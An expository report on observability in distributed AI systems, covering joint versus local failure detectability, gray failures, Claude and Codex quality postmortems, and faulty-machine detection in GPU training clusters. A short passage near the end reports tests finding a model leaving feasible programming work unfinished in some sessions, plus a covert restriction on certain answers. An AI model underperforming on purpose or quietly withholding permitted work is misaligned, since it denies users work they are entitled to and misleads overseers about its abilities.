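# Observability of distributed AI systems: failures visible only from several vantage points

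## What makes a failure visible only from several positions

Observability is how well an observer can work out a system's internal state from the data it produces. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea in control theory around 1960, and software engineers later applied it to programs that run across many computers. The data from these programs are mostly logs (dated records of events), metrics (numbers sampled over time, such as requests per second) and traces. A trace is a linked record of all the steps that one task caused, across every component that worked on it.

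A distributed AI system consists of many parts that run separately and keep separate records. The parts may be machines, such as the many servers that run copies of a chatbot's model, or the many chips that share the work of training a model. They may be models, as when several lenders each score the same applicant with their own software. They may also be agents, which are language models that run in a loop of planning, acting through tools and observing the result. A team of agents often has one owner, while agents that meet in a market usually belong to different owners.

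AI systems are hard to monitor even when they aren't distributed. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, making wrong decisions while they keep running, with no crash or error message. They held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking, finance and online retail, and argue that existing tools capture pieces of information in isolation, so staff have to match error flags across systems by hand and ask other teams what changed. In a distributed system, some failures leave no clear sign in any one of those pieces.

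### The terms

A vantage point is a position from which an observer can record part of a system, such as one agent's log, one server's metrics, a user's screen or another company's books. The local view is everything the observer can record from there. A joint view combines the local views from several vantage points, with entries about the same task, moment or person matched to one another. Two logs that use different clocks and different names for the same customer remain two local views until their entries are matched, even if they are stored in the same folder.

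Monitoring means watching a running system continuously for signs of failure. *On Observability and Monitoring of Distributed Systems* (Niedermaier, Koetter and colleagues, 2019) quotes a broader definition from the engineering body IEEE, which also includes recording, analysing and verifying a system's operation. An audit is a bounded examination against a standard, usually of one system or organisation at a time.

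In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a monitor returns one of three verdicts on whether a run meets a requirement: true, false, or a question mark while the observations fit both.

### Local and joint detectability

Call one history of the whole system a run, and write it r. Observer i gets only a projection of the run, P_i(r), which is what remains after deleting every event that i cannot record. Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, give a small example: if the events are a and b, and an observer records only a, then the run abbab leaves the record aa. Some of the possible runs are healthy and the others are failing. With n observers, there are two cases to tell apart:

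- A failure is locally detectable if some single observer i has P_i(f) ≠ P_i(h) for every failing run f and every healthy run h. That observer's record alone separates the failing runs from the healthy ones.
- A failure is only jointly detectable if no single observer can do this, but the whole tuple (P_1(r), ..., P_n(r)) differs between every failing run and every healthy run.

A failing run and a healthy run may also leave identical records at every position. Comparing records then cannot distinguish them, and only a new sensor will help. Tripakis and Rudie show that the joint view is sufficient exactly when no such pair of runs exists.

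One example of joint detection has two observers, one of whom records only a's and the other only b's. The letters could stand for an order and a payment. In a healthy run the two events alternate, as in ab or abab, while a failing run has extra b's at the end. In the failing run abb, the first observer records one a, as in the healthy run ab. The second records two b's, as in the healthy run abab. Neither can detect the failure alone, but comparing their counts reveals it, because a healthy run has equal numbers of a's and b's.

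Suppose that two server rooms each have a thermometer and the failure is a fire in either room. Neither thermometer separates all failing runs from all healthy ones, since each measures only its own room, so the failure meets the definition of only jointly detectable. Yet two separate alarms would detect it without anyone comparing the readings. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (2010) uses the term codiagnosable for such systems, in which at least one local diagnoser detects each fault and none raises a false alarm. The cases of most interest here are those where separate alarms also fail, as with the orders and payments.

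Observers can jointly detect a failure if their combined records differ between healthy and failing runs. This is a weaker requirement than being "jointly fully observable", which in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) describes a system whose complete state follows from the agents' combined views. It can still be hard to establish in advance whether the records will differ. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (2026) proves that no algorithm can always find the answer for one broad class of such problems.

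### A shared budget and two coins

Suppose two agents share a budget of 100, and each may spend up to 60. If each spends 55, both logs pass a check against the individual limit, but together the agents have spent 110, which is over the shared budget.

Here P_1(r) is the first agent's spending, s_1, and P_2(r) is the second's, s_2. The run fails when s_1 + s_2 > 100. Any value of s_1 also occurs in a healthy run where the second agent spent nothing, so a monitor with only the first agent's log can never establish that the budget was exceeded. It can rule this out if s_1 is 40 or less, because the second agent's limit then keeps the total within 100. If s_1 is from 41 to 60, the monitor can do neither, and the right verdict is Bollig's question mark.

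The log still provides a hint. Suppose each agent is equally likely to spend any whole number from 0 to 60, independently of the other. Overspending then happens in about 6 percent of all runs, but in about 25 percent of those in which the first agent spends 55. An alarm raised whenever the first agent spends 55 would be wrong about three times out of four, though it would still be better than guessing.

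A single monitor would be enough here if it were a counter on the account that both agents draw from, because it would record the sum. Adding that counter to the list of observers makes the failure locally detectable. Whether a failure is "only jointly detectable" therefore always depends on the list of vantage points, and so partly on where the sensors happen to be. Changing the rule to limit each agent to 50 would also let the local checks protect the total, but neither agent could then use what the other leaves over.

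Real agents behave much like the ones in the example. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of agents a task with a shared budget of 20 commands and ran it five times under each of several conditions. Ordinary teams exceeded the budget in all five runs, issuing 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see the running total, the median fell to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. Teams stayed within the budget only when the software around the agents refused the 21st command or when each role had a fixed quota. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the gap between these last two conditions and the others is wide. The results also show that a joint view can reveal a failure without preventing it.

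The second example is more extreme. Two monitors each record one fair coin flip, and the system fails if the flips match. If the first monitor records heads, the second is equally likely to have recorded heads, which is a failure, or tails, which is not. So whatever rule the first monitor uses to judge whether the system failed, it will be right half the time, and the same is true of the second. Someone with both records can always tell whether the system failed.

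Information theory puts numbers on this. The mutual information I(X; F) is the amount of uncertainty about F that knowing X removes, measured in bits. Let F stand for whether the system fails, and X_1 and X_2 for the two flips. Since failure is as likely as not, F carries one bit of uncertainty, and

I(X_1; F) = I(X_2; F) = 0 bits, while I(X_1, X_2; F) = 1 bit.

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats the question of whether two coin flips match as the standard case of synergistic information, which the whole set of records carries but no single record does. (The usual version asks whether the flips differ, which is equivalent.) *Bits and Pieces* (2020) works through the odds of a match, which start at one to one and stay there after learning the result of either flip alone.

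A cleverer local monitor might find a better hint in the budget example, but no local monitor could find one in the coin example. Heng tested something close to the coin example on a language model, with 40 tasks in which the model had to name the current version of a shared setting from a log of changes. The last entry was missing, and the rest of the log fitted three possible answers equally well. With longer reasoning, a second agent as reviewer or a majority vote over five attempts, the model still got only 12 to 17 answers right, and none of these results was significantly better than chance. When one added sentence stated the current version, the model got all 40 right.

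### Three kinds of case

People often say that no single monitor caught a failure, but they don't always mean it in the strict sense above. This report uses its own classification to sort such cases into three kinds: differential observability, pooled weak evidence and relational failure. It assigns each later case to one or more of these kinds.

Differential observability occurs when one observer sees a failure while the observer responsible for detecting it sees a healthy system. The term comes from *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a paper about incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Engineers call the resulting problem a gray failure. In one type of incident, programs inside a virtual machine lost most of their network connection. The manager responsible for the machine did not detect the problem, because the machine's heartbeats (regular signals that it is running) reached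 the manager by a separate local route. No repair began until a user complained.

A failure of this kind can be detected locally, but not from where the monitor is. Huang and colleagues suggest improving the monitor by having it read the virtual machine's own performance counters. But they think it infeasible for a cloud provider to measure everything that every customer's application experiences, so they expect the monitor to keep missing some of it.

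Pooled weak evidence consists of signs that are too faint to act on in any one local view but become clear when many are added up or compared. Suppose a fault raises the rate of failed requests from 1 percent to 2 percent. A server that has handled 100 requests will average one failure when healthy and two under the fault, a difference too small to justify an alarm. Across 100 such servers, the expected totals are 100 and 200, and if requests fail independently, chance variation around the healthy total is only about 10. Huang and colleagues describe the same approach for network devices that drop packets at random. A single lost packet gives almost no indication of which device is at fault, but probes from many machines can supply enough data to identify it statistically.

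These cases don't fit the strict definition well, because each local view carries some information and pooling only adds more. One server could also collect 10,000 requests by itself, given time. Pooling detects faults sooner, and it can detect faults that are too brief or too scattered to leave enough evidence at any one position.

A relational failure lies in the relation between local views that are each acceptable alone. The overspent budget and the matching coins are both examples. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives another, proving by construction that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together exactly when a number in one matches a number in the other. Testing the agents one at a time, however thoroughly, will not find this failure.

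Even comparing the views two at a time may fall short. In another of Heng's experiments, agents matched terms between several specialist vocabularies, under the rule that two distinct terms of one vocabulary must never end up as equivalent. A chain of individually plausible matches can break this rule by leading out of a vocabulary and back to a different term in it. An agent that saw all the vocabularies left no such conflict in 40 tasks. When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies, 9 of the 40 merged results contained one. A check on each pair found none of the nine, and a check on the whole network found them all. (Repairing them cost a little accuracy elsewhere, because the agents dropped more matches than they needed to.)

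### One owner's log and records held apart

The term "distributed monitoring" covers two different arrangements. In one, a single owner has many sensors and can send all their data to a central log. In the other, the records belong to parties who do not share them. The mathematics of detection is the same in both, but the practical problems differ.

An owner with a central log may still lack an overall view of the system, even though the log contains the data needed for one. Niedermaier and colleagues interviewed 28 software professionals in 2019, and the lack of an overview came up repeatedly. One participant said that when users complained, it took several rounds of escalation and teleconferences to discuss where the fault was. There was too much data, and often nobody had the job of looking at the whole system. Common identifiers, synchronised clocks and putting someone in charge would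 mostly address this, but only within the company. The interviewees also described blind spots at components from outside suppliers, whose internal figures they usually could not get.

When separate parties hold the records, one party cannot produce the joint view by improving its own engineering. Tripakis and Rudie note that joint detection presupposes a central point that receives every observer's record. A failure is therefore jointly detectable if the records together contain enough information to reveal it, even if nobody can combine them. Franco and Gershenson similarly distinguish between what a monitor can compute and what it can observe. They write that a monitor with access to every agent's records would face a problem of computation instead of observation, but in practice the agents may belong to different parties with their own safety systems.

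*Virtual Modules in Discrete-Event Systems* (2013) distinguishes three designs. In a centralised design, all observations are at one site. In a decentralised design, local diagnosers report to a central node but don't talk to each other. In a distributed design, each site observes one module and the sites may communicate. The decentralised and distributed designs can work without anyone handing over a full log, so they matter when the owners are rivals or the data are private.

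Single-point monitoring is simpler than any of these because it has only one projection, P_i, and a rule for raising an alarm. Adding more such monitors does not create a joint view if each applies its rule to its own data and nobody compares the results. An audit can go much deeper than a monitor, into code, contracts and old records, but it has a limited scope and an end date. An auditor of the first agent in the budget example would find spending of 55 against a limit of 60 and could correctly certify it. The auditor would find the overspending only if the audit covered both agents and their common account, and if the audit standard included a requirement on total spending.

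## Claude's uneven quality in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, is close to being a single owner with a central log. Even so, it twice took weeks to find out why some users were getting worse answers. It published a postmortem (an engineering account of an incident) each time, so outsiders can compare the evidence from its tests, staff, users and server data.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

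When someone sends Claude a request, a router picks a server, which generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the servers use three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

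The first bug began on August 5, when the router started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load balancing change on August 29 raised the share, which peaked at 16 percent in one hour on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. As a result, some users had a run of bad answers while others had none.

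The second bug came from a wrong setting that engineers deployed to the TPU servers on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so an answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might have an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third was a fault in Google's compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs. Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips must coordinate to find the most probable next tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished because calculations that should have agreed on it used different numerical precision, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in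 a shortcut for finding the top tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), and even turning on debugging tools could change its behaviour.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first, but these measures didn't reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI, and the other two bugs didn't affect either platform. Two customers could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of the same model in the same week.

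Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic had a record of both events but didn't immediately connect them. Its privacy rules slowed the search further by limiting when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug.

Anthropic found the causes one at a time. In a status notice quoted by Willison, it attributed 56.5 hours of poor quality in Opus 4.1, ending on August 28, to a software rollout. Those dates match the corrupted output, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days. In the September 9 entry of its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic listed two resolved bugs and credited detailed community reports with helping to isolate them. Three days later it added that the second bug had also affected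 Opus 3. For the compiler fault, engineers eventually built a small test program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs.

### How an average hides a bad group of servers

Some invented scores show why a general quality test could miss the misrouting. Suppose that a correctly configured server answers 80 percent of test questions correctly and a wrongly configured one answers 70 percent. If 16 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score is

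0.84 × 80 + 0.16 × 70 = 78.4 percent,

a drop of 1.6 points. The standard error of a test score, which measures its typical chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For p = 0.8 and n = 500 it is 1.8 points. The drop is smaller than the test's ordinary noise.

Suppose the testers put 500 questions to each group of servers separately. They should get scores of about 80 and 70, and the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. The 10-point gap is 3.7 standard errors, which chance would very rarely produce. To see the diluted drop equally clearly by comparing a test before the fault with one during it, they would need about 17,000 questions in each test. At the early August rate of 0.8 percent, the average would fall by only 0.08 points, and each test would need almost seven million questions.

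All this assumes that test questions pass through the same router as users' requests. A test that goes straight to a correctly configured server would show no drop.

A user whose conversation kept being routed to a bad server got the full 10-point drop. But the standard error over 20 tasks is about 9 points, so someone who gave Claude that many could hardly tell the fault from bad luck. Each complaint was therefore weak evidence, and the complaints became convincing only as they accumulated.

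A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many people. Anthropic found that about 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, its programming agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If each message had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 44 messages would have about a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted.

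### Three product changes in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the next decline to three changes in the software around the model, not to the servers. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products.

| Change | In effect | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Answers seemed less intelligent |
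| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The changes affected different traffic at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A week before the postmortem, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a rival theory that the model hadn't got worse and users were just noticing its flaws more as the novelty wore off. Users told the company that the model had got worse, and Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

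Internal tests of the lower default showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which Anthropic judged a good trade. Its monitoring had worked in this case, but it had misjudged what users wanted, and it reversed the change after they disagreed.

The deletion bug was much harder to find, and tracing its cause took over a week. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the model has a record of why it took earlier steps. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the software cleared it on every turn from then on. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. Staff were running an internal experiment that made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to the display suppressed it in most command-line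 sessions, even in the public version.

Other users were complaining that they reached their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug behind the quality complaints also caused this, because deleting part of the conversation history stopped the servers from reusing their stored copy of it.

The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop, and they withdrew the instruction.

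Some users also had enough data of their own to measure a decline. The developer benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, used Claude to analyse logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The model read 6.6 files per edit until February 12 and 2.0 after March 8. The analysis attributed the decline to a setting that removed the model's reasoning from the logs, because the setting had spread to all sessions in the same week that quality seemed to collapse.

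Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny that this setting only hid the reasoning from users. He pointed to two other changes. In February Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort. The logs showed a change in behaviour but couldn't show which of several simultaneous changes had caused it.

The two periods in the logs also aren't strictly comparable, because the developer ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February and between five and ten or more in March. But the number of files read per edit was already falling in mid-February, before any of the three changes described in Anthropic's postmortem.

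Cherny also matched one user's transcripts to Anthropic's own data by hand. The user had submitted feedback on five sessions and posted the identifiers, which allowed Cherny to read the transcripts and find the matching data. The data showed that every request had been sent with effort set to high, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. In the transcripts, the turns with invented facts had no reasoning, while those with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected the system that lets the model choose how long to reason, and suggested switching it off. The user tried this and still got poor results.

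### Gray failure in cloud computing

Claude's users often noticed faults that Anthropic's tests had missed, as in the gray failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In the model that Huang and colleagues proposed, a system provides a service to an "app", which can be a program, another system or a person. Inside the system, an observer gathers information about its health and a reactor starts repairs when the observer finds a fault. This gives four possible cases:

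- The app and the observer both find the system healthy, so there is at most a hidden fault.
- The app finds a failure and the observer doesn't. This is gray failure, and no repair begins.
- The observer finds a fault before the app does, and the reactor can fix it early.
- Both find a failure, and repair should soon follow.

In August 2025 the apps were Claude's users, the observer was Anthropic's set of tests, and the engineers were the reactor.

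Gray failures often develop in stages, from a minor hidden fault to a partial failure that only users notice, and then to a breakdown that everyone notices. In one Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that assigned data to servers. The program kept sending data until the server crashed, then sent more after each restart. When the system eventually removed the server, the others took on its load and began to fail too. Customers' virtual machines had been recording storage errors well before the storage service detected a problem.

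Redundancy can make gray failures worse. Suppose a data centre has n core switches, and answering one request involves m messages, each of which passes through a random switch. The chance that at least one message passes through a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With 4 switches and 20 messages, it is 99.7 percent, so one slow switch delays almost every request. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. A long Claude Code session has a similar problem, since each extra message is another chance to reach a bad server.

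Huang and colleagues also describe teams that blamed one another because nobody had clear evidence. When virtual machines lost their disks, the fault could lie in computing, storage or the network. Engineers settled many such cases by plotting disk failures from many machines against the network's layout, which revealed overloaded storage or a switch that had restarted.

The paper separates intrinsic gray failures, which no single component can detect because each has only a partial view, from extrinsic ones, which a better observer could detect on its own. It reports that many of the cases it examined were intrinsic but gives no count.

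### Panorama

In 2018, Huang, Guo and colleagues turned the idea into a working system called Panorama, described in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*. When a program's request to another program returns an error, the first program usually retries or gives up without reporting the error elsewhere. Panorama makes it report the error as well.

A tool first scans the source code for places where one component calls another, and inserts a reporting instruction at each. Each report records the calling component, the component called, the latter's apparent health and the task under way. Panorama shares these reports among the machines that deal with the same component. It then summarises each reporter's recent reports and takes a majority vote across reporters, separately for each kind of task. This prevents a single faulty reporter from causing a healthy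 component to be judged as failed.

The researchers reproduced 15 gray failures from four widely used data systems. Panorama detected all 15, each in under 7 seconds. Only one of the existing detectors they tried caught any failures within 300 seconds, and it caught just one, after 86 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the existing detectors, because the researchers picked failures in which the system had appeared healthy. In a separate 25-hour run without injected faults, 705 of Panorama's 797,219 verdicts were false alarms, all in the first 22 seconds while the system was starting.

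Panorama's first version missed a failure in which a component put its requests in a queue, got an immediate acknowledgement and reported success, although the thread that should have processed them had died. The researchers added a "pending" status, which becomes a negative report if no result follows. Panorama also wrongly declared a healthy component faulty when many reporters were overloaded at once, because their mistaken reports outnumbered the accurate ones in the majority vote.

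Panorama depends on errors that software can recognise, such as a missing reply or a damaged file. A misrouted request to Claude still produced a fluent answer, and the calling program would have recorded a success. Often only the user could tell that the answer was poor.

### From cloud services to AI models

Huang and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2024 talk on how Azure had put differential observability into practice, but it was about cloud services in general. The closest counterpart in model serving is OpenAI's investigation of its programming agent, Codex, though it doesn't cite the earlier research. Tibo (2025) explains in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that users complained for weeks while staff use and the main product statistics showed nothing wrong.

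OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. It also tested each type of hardware separately and built statistical models to see whether users were more likely to stop using Codex after particular machines or software versions had served them. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in the tests, and the data on departing users partly supported this finding, so OpenAI removed that hardware. The team found no single large cause, but it did find a bug that made answers switch language in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

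The investigation missed at least one fault, which existed only on some users' own computers. Since October 1, 2025, Codex had been deleting settings that tell programs where to find their software libraries. johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* reports that affected programs kept working but used slower methods, and that one calculation took 11 times as long. The developer could see one of these settings in an ordinary terminal but found it empty inside Codex, which better records from OpenAI's servers would not have revealed. OpenAI merged a fix on January 9, 2026, one day after receiving the report.

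Comparing servers would also have been useless for a later problem at OpenAI, because every server running an affected model would have had the same fault. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an April 2026 postmortem on why Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into unrelated code. OpenAI traced the behavior to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards some answers over others, and found it in every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

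### Would a better monitor have been enough?

In hindsight, most of Anthropic's six faults could have been detected from a single vantage point. A check for unexpected characters can detect corrupted output on a single server, and Anthropic has added one. A rule comparing each request's length with the type of server that received it could have caught the misrouting at the first wrong message. Leaving a session of the public product idle for an hour, in a setup where the display change didn't suppress the bug, would have exposed the deleted reasoning. A broader test did expose the harmful instruction. None of these faults was only jointly detectable in the strict sense, and in Huang and colleagues' terms they were mostly extrinsic.

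Anthropic's remedies fit this reading. After the 2025 bugs, it promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. These measures improve a single vantage point. They would work much better if every result were labeled with the group of servers that produced it, because an average over all traffic would still dilute failures confined to one group. After the 2026 problems, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would test every change to the model's instructions more broadly.

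The case for several views is stronger for finding causes. In late August 2025, three problems overlapped, and even a perfect measure of average quality would have shown them as a single decline. To separate them, someone had to match complaints to models, platforms and dates. User reports were also a source of ideas for tests, since a check for idle sessions is obvious only after somebody has described the symptoms. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with ultimately allowing it to find and fix the 2026 problems.

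Reviewing the code from all the relevant repositories together might have caught the deletion bug before release. The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the programming interface and the model's reasoning feature. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the code from all these repositories, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. Anthropic now plans to give reviewers this context, but it didn't report testing Opus 4.7 without it, so it's unclear how much the context helped.

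More recently, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) that Anthropic's tests found its model Mythos 5.2 leaving feasible programming work unfinished in 6 to 13 percent of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4 percent for the earlier Fable 5.1. The tests measured how often this happened, but the company still asked users for their session identifiers to explain individual complaints about unfinished tasks.

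Anthropic also admitted that for two days in June 2026 it had secretly limited some answers about developing advanced AI models, affecting about 0.03 percent of traffic. It called the secrecy a mistake and now shows a message when it blocks a request. Without such a message, even an affected user who kept careful logs could not have reliably told a deliberate limit from a bug.

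## Faulty machines in large training runs

A training cluster, like Anthropic's servers, usually has one owner who can collect data from every machine. But machines that train a model together depend on one another far more than servers that answer separate users do, so a fault in one machine is easy to notice and hard to trace.

### How one machine slows down thousands

Developers train large language models on graphics processors (GPUs), typically with eight in each machine. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, cites Meta's use of 32,000 GPUs for one model. Such training is normally synchronous, which means that all the GPUs move through it in step. The model is usually too big for one GPU, so a group of GPUs holds each copy, and each step goes as follows:

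1. Each group takes a different batch of text.
2. It calculates how wrong the model's predictions are (the loss) and how each of the model's weights should change to reduce the loss (the gradient).
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group applies the same averaged change, and the next step begins.

Nobody can finish the averaging until every group has contributed. In a simple case with one copy of the model per machine, machine i needs c_i seconds for its own computation and the exchange takes e seconds. The step then takes

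T = max(c_1, ..., c_n) + e

on every machine, because the fast ones wait for the slowest.

Other faults spread in a similar way. If one GPU stops, the rest wait at the exchange until a timer runs out. Wang notes that the first GPU to report the timeout may be healthy. A wrong number from one GPU enters the average, so every GPU receives the same wrong result.

*Minder* (Deng, Shi et al., 2024) describes a ByteDance job on 128 machines that ran slowly for 40 minutes. Inside one machine, a link between components had slowed from 6.4 to 4 gigabits per second. Data backed up in the machine's network card, which sent many pause signals to other machines. Network traffic then fell from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second on all the machines, and their GPUs did less work. Several teams checked the software, network, storage and hardware before they found the cause. The pause signals would have pointed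 to the faulty machine, but nobody checked them promptly.

*Guard* (2026) reports that routine health checks mostly test whether a machine works correctly, and often pass machines that work slowly. A machine can therefore slow a training run while its health checks show no fault. This is an example of differential observability, as in Azure's gray failures.

Slowdowns of this kind are common. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 GPUs, cites a study in which 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow workers, with an average delay of about 35 percent. Another study found them in 42.5 percent of jobs and estimated that they wasted 10.4 percent of GPU time. The operators of the 504-GPU cluster didn't record the speed of each step, so they found slow machines only by noticing that some sessions ran slower than others.

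### Four machines and one metric

Suppose four machines train a model together, and machine D has a fault. The times are in seconds per step.

| Machine | Own computation | Waiting | Exchange | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| B | 1.02 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| D | 1.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.50 |

The time for the whole step is the same on every machine, so it can't identify the faulty one. Computation time differs between machines, but an alarm with a fixed threshold could still miss the fault. Suppose the cluster also trains a larger model that normally needs 1.40 seconds of computation, and the engineers have set the alarm at 1.50 seconds. D's 1.30 seconds won't trigger it. If they lower the threshold to 1.20, the alarm will catch D, but it will also go off on every healthy machine that trains the larger model.

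Peer comparison takes its standard of normal from the other machines in the same job. The median computation time is 1.01 seconds. The four machines differ from it by 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.29 seconds, and the median of these differences is 0.02. D is 14.5 times this typical difference from the median, while C, the next furthest, is only 1.5 times. Wang's system uses a rule of this type, flagging machine i if

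|τ_i − m| > κd,

where τ_i is its time, m is the median, d is the typical difference and κ sets the sensitivity. Any κ from 2 to 14 would flag only D.

The mean and standard deviation would work badly here. D is only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, because its own reading inflates the standard deviation. In a group of four, no reading can be more than √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations from the mean.

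The fault is in one machine, but the evidence for it is the difference between D's time and its peers' times, since 1.30 seconds is an acceptable reading by itself. A monitor on D could also find the fault if it had an expected time for this job, for instance from D's own history. Wang considers this option but prefers to compare peers, because the normal time varies with the layer of the model, the input and the stage of training.

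### Minder

ByteDance and Tsinghua University built Minder, a system that compares whole machines. Deng and colleagues list 21 metrics that it collects every second, including processor and memory use, network traffic, pause signals, and the temperature, power draw and activity of the GPUs. Minder uses only some of them for detection.

Detecting faulty machines requires several metrics because no single metric is abnormal in every fault. Memory errors were the most common fault, at 38.9 percent of the total. Processor use was abnormal in 80 percent of them, and the rate of pause signals in only 8.6 percent. When links inside a machine were slow, the rate of pause signals was always abnormal and processor use never was. Processor use helps identify a faulty machine when a program on it dies, because activity there drops while the other machines keep running for a while as they wait.

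Minder looks for a faulty machine as follows:

1. It lines up the machines' readings by time and puts them on a common scale.
2. It picks one metric, starting with those that were most sensitive to past faults, and takes a short window of readings from each machine, for example eight seconds.
3. A small neural network compresses each window into a few numbers and reconstructs it. The network has learned mostly from healthy machines, so this removes random jitter while unusual patterns still stand out. Each metric has its own network, of a type called an LSTM-VAE.
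4. For each machine, Minder adds up the distances between its reconstructed window, z_i, and everyone else's: D_i = Σ_j ‖z_i − z_j‖. It adjusts these sums for the number of machines. If the largest exceeds a threshold, that machine becomes a candidate.
5. It moves the window forward by one second and repeats the comparison. If the same machine remains the candidate for about four minutes, Minder raises an alarm. If no machine does, it tries the next metric.

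Calculated directly from the computation times in the example, the sums would be 0.34, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.90, with D again far from the rest. The four-minute rule filters out brief disturbances, and most of the faults the researchers examined caused abnormal readings for more than five minutes.

The researchers collected 150 confirmed faults over nine months, using the first three months to train the networks and the rest to test them. Minder's precision was 0.904, so about nine in ten of its alarms were correct. Its recall, the share of faults it identified, was 0.883. A method based on a standard statistical measure of distance had a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.767. The dataset contains only single-machine faults that engineers could confirm by hand, which may inflate both methods' scores, although single-machine faults made up 99 percent of all cases.

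The paper reports an average reaction time of 3.6 seconds for Minder, which covers only fetching and processing the data once a check starts. Minder runs about every eight minutes and needs four minutes of abnormal readings, so an alarm would typically come four to 12 minutes after the fault begins. Manual diagnosis was much slower, taking over half an hour on average and sometimes days.

More frequent measurements can reveal faults that one-second readings miss. In one experiment, researchers slowed links in two of four machines and measured network traffic every millisecond. Healthy network cards sent their data in a burst and then sent nothing while they waited, whereas the affected ones sent at a steady, low rate. Averaged over a second, the two patterns would look much alike, because each card had the same amount of data to send.

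Sometimes a slow connection holds up a whole group of GPUs, and timing identifies only the group. Wang's solution is to compare the slow groups, since each GPU belongs to several. In one example, GPUs 4 and 5 form a slow group, and so do GPUs 4 and 12. Only GPU 4 is in both, so its machine is the one to replace.

### Wrong numbers without an error

In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports from 2024, in which Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption and Google estimated one event every week or two.

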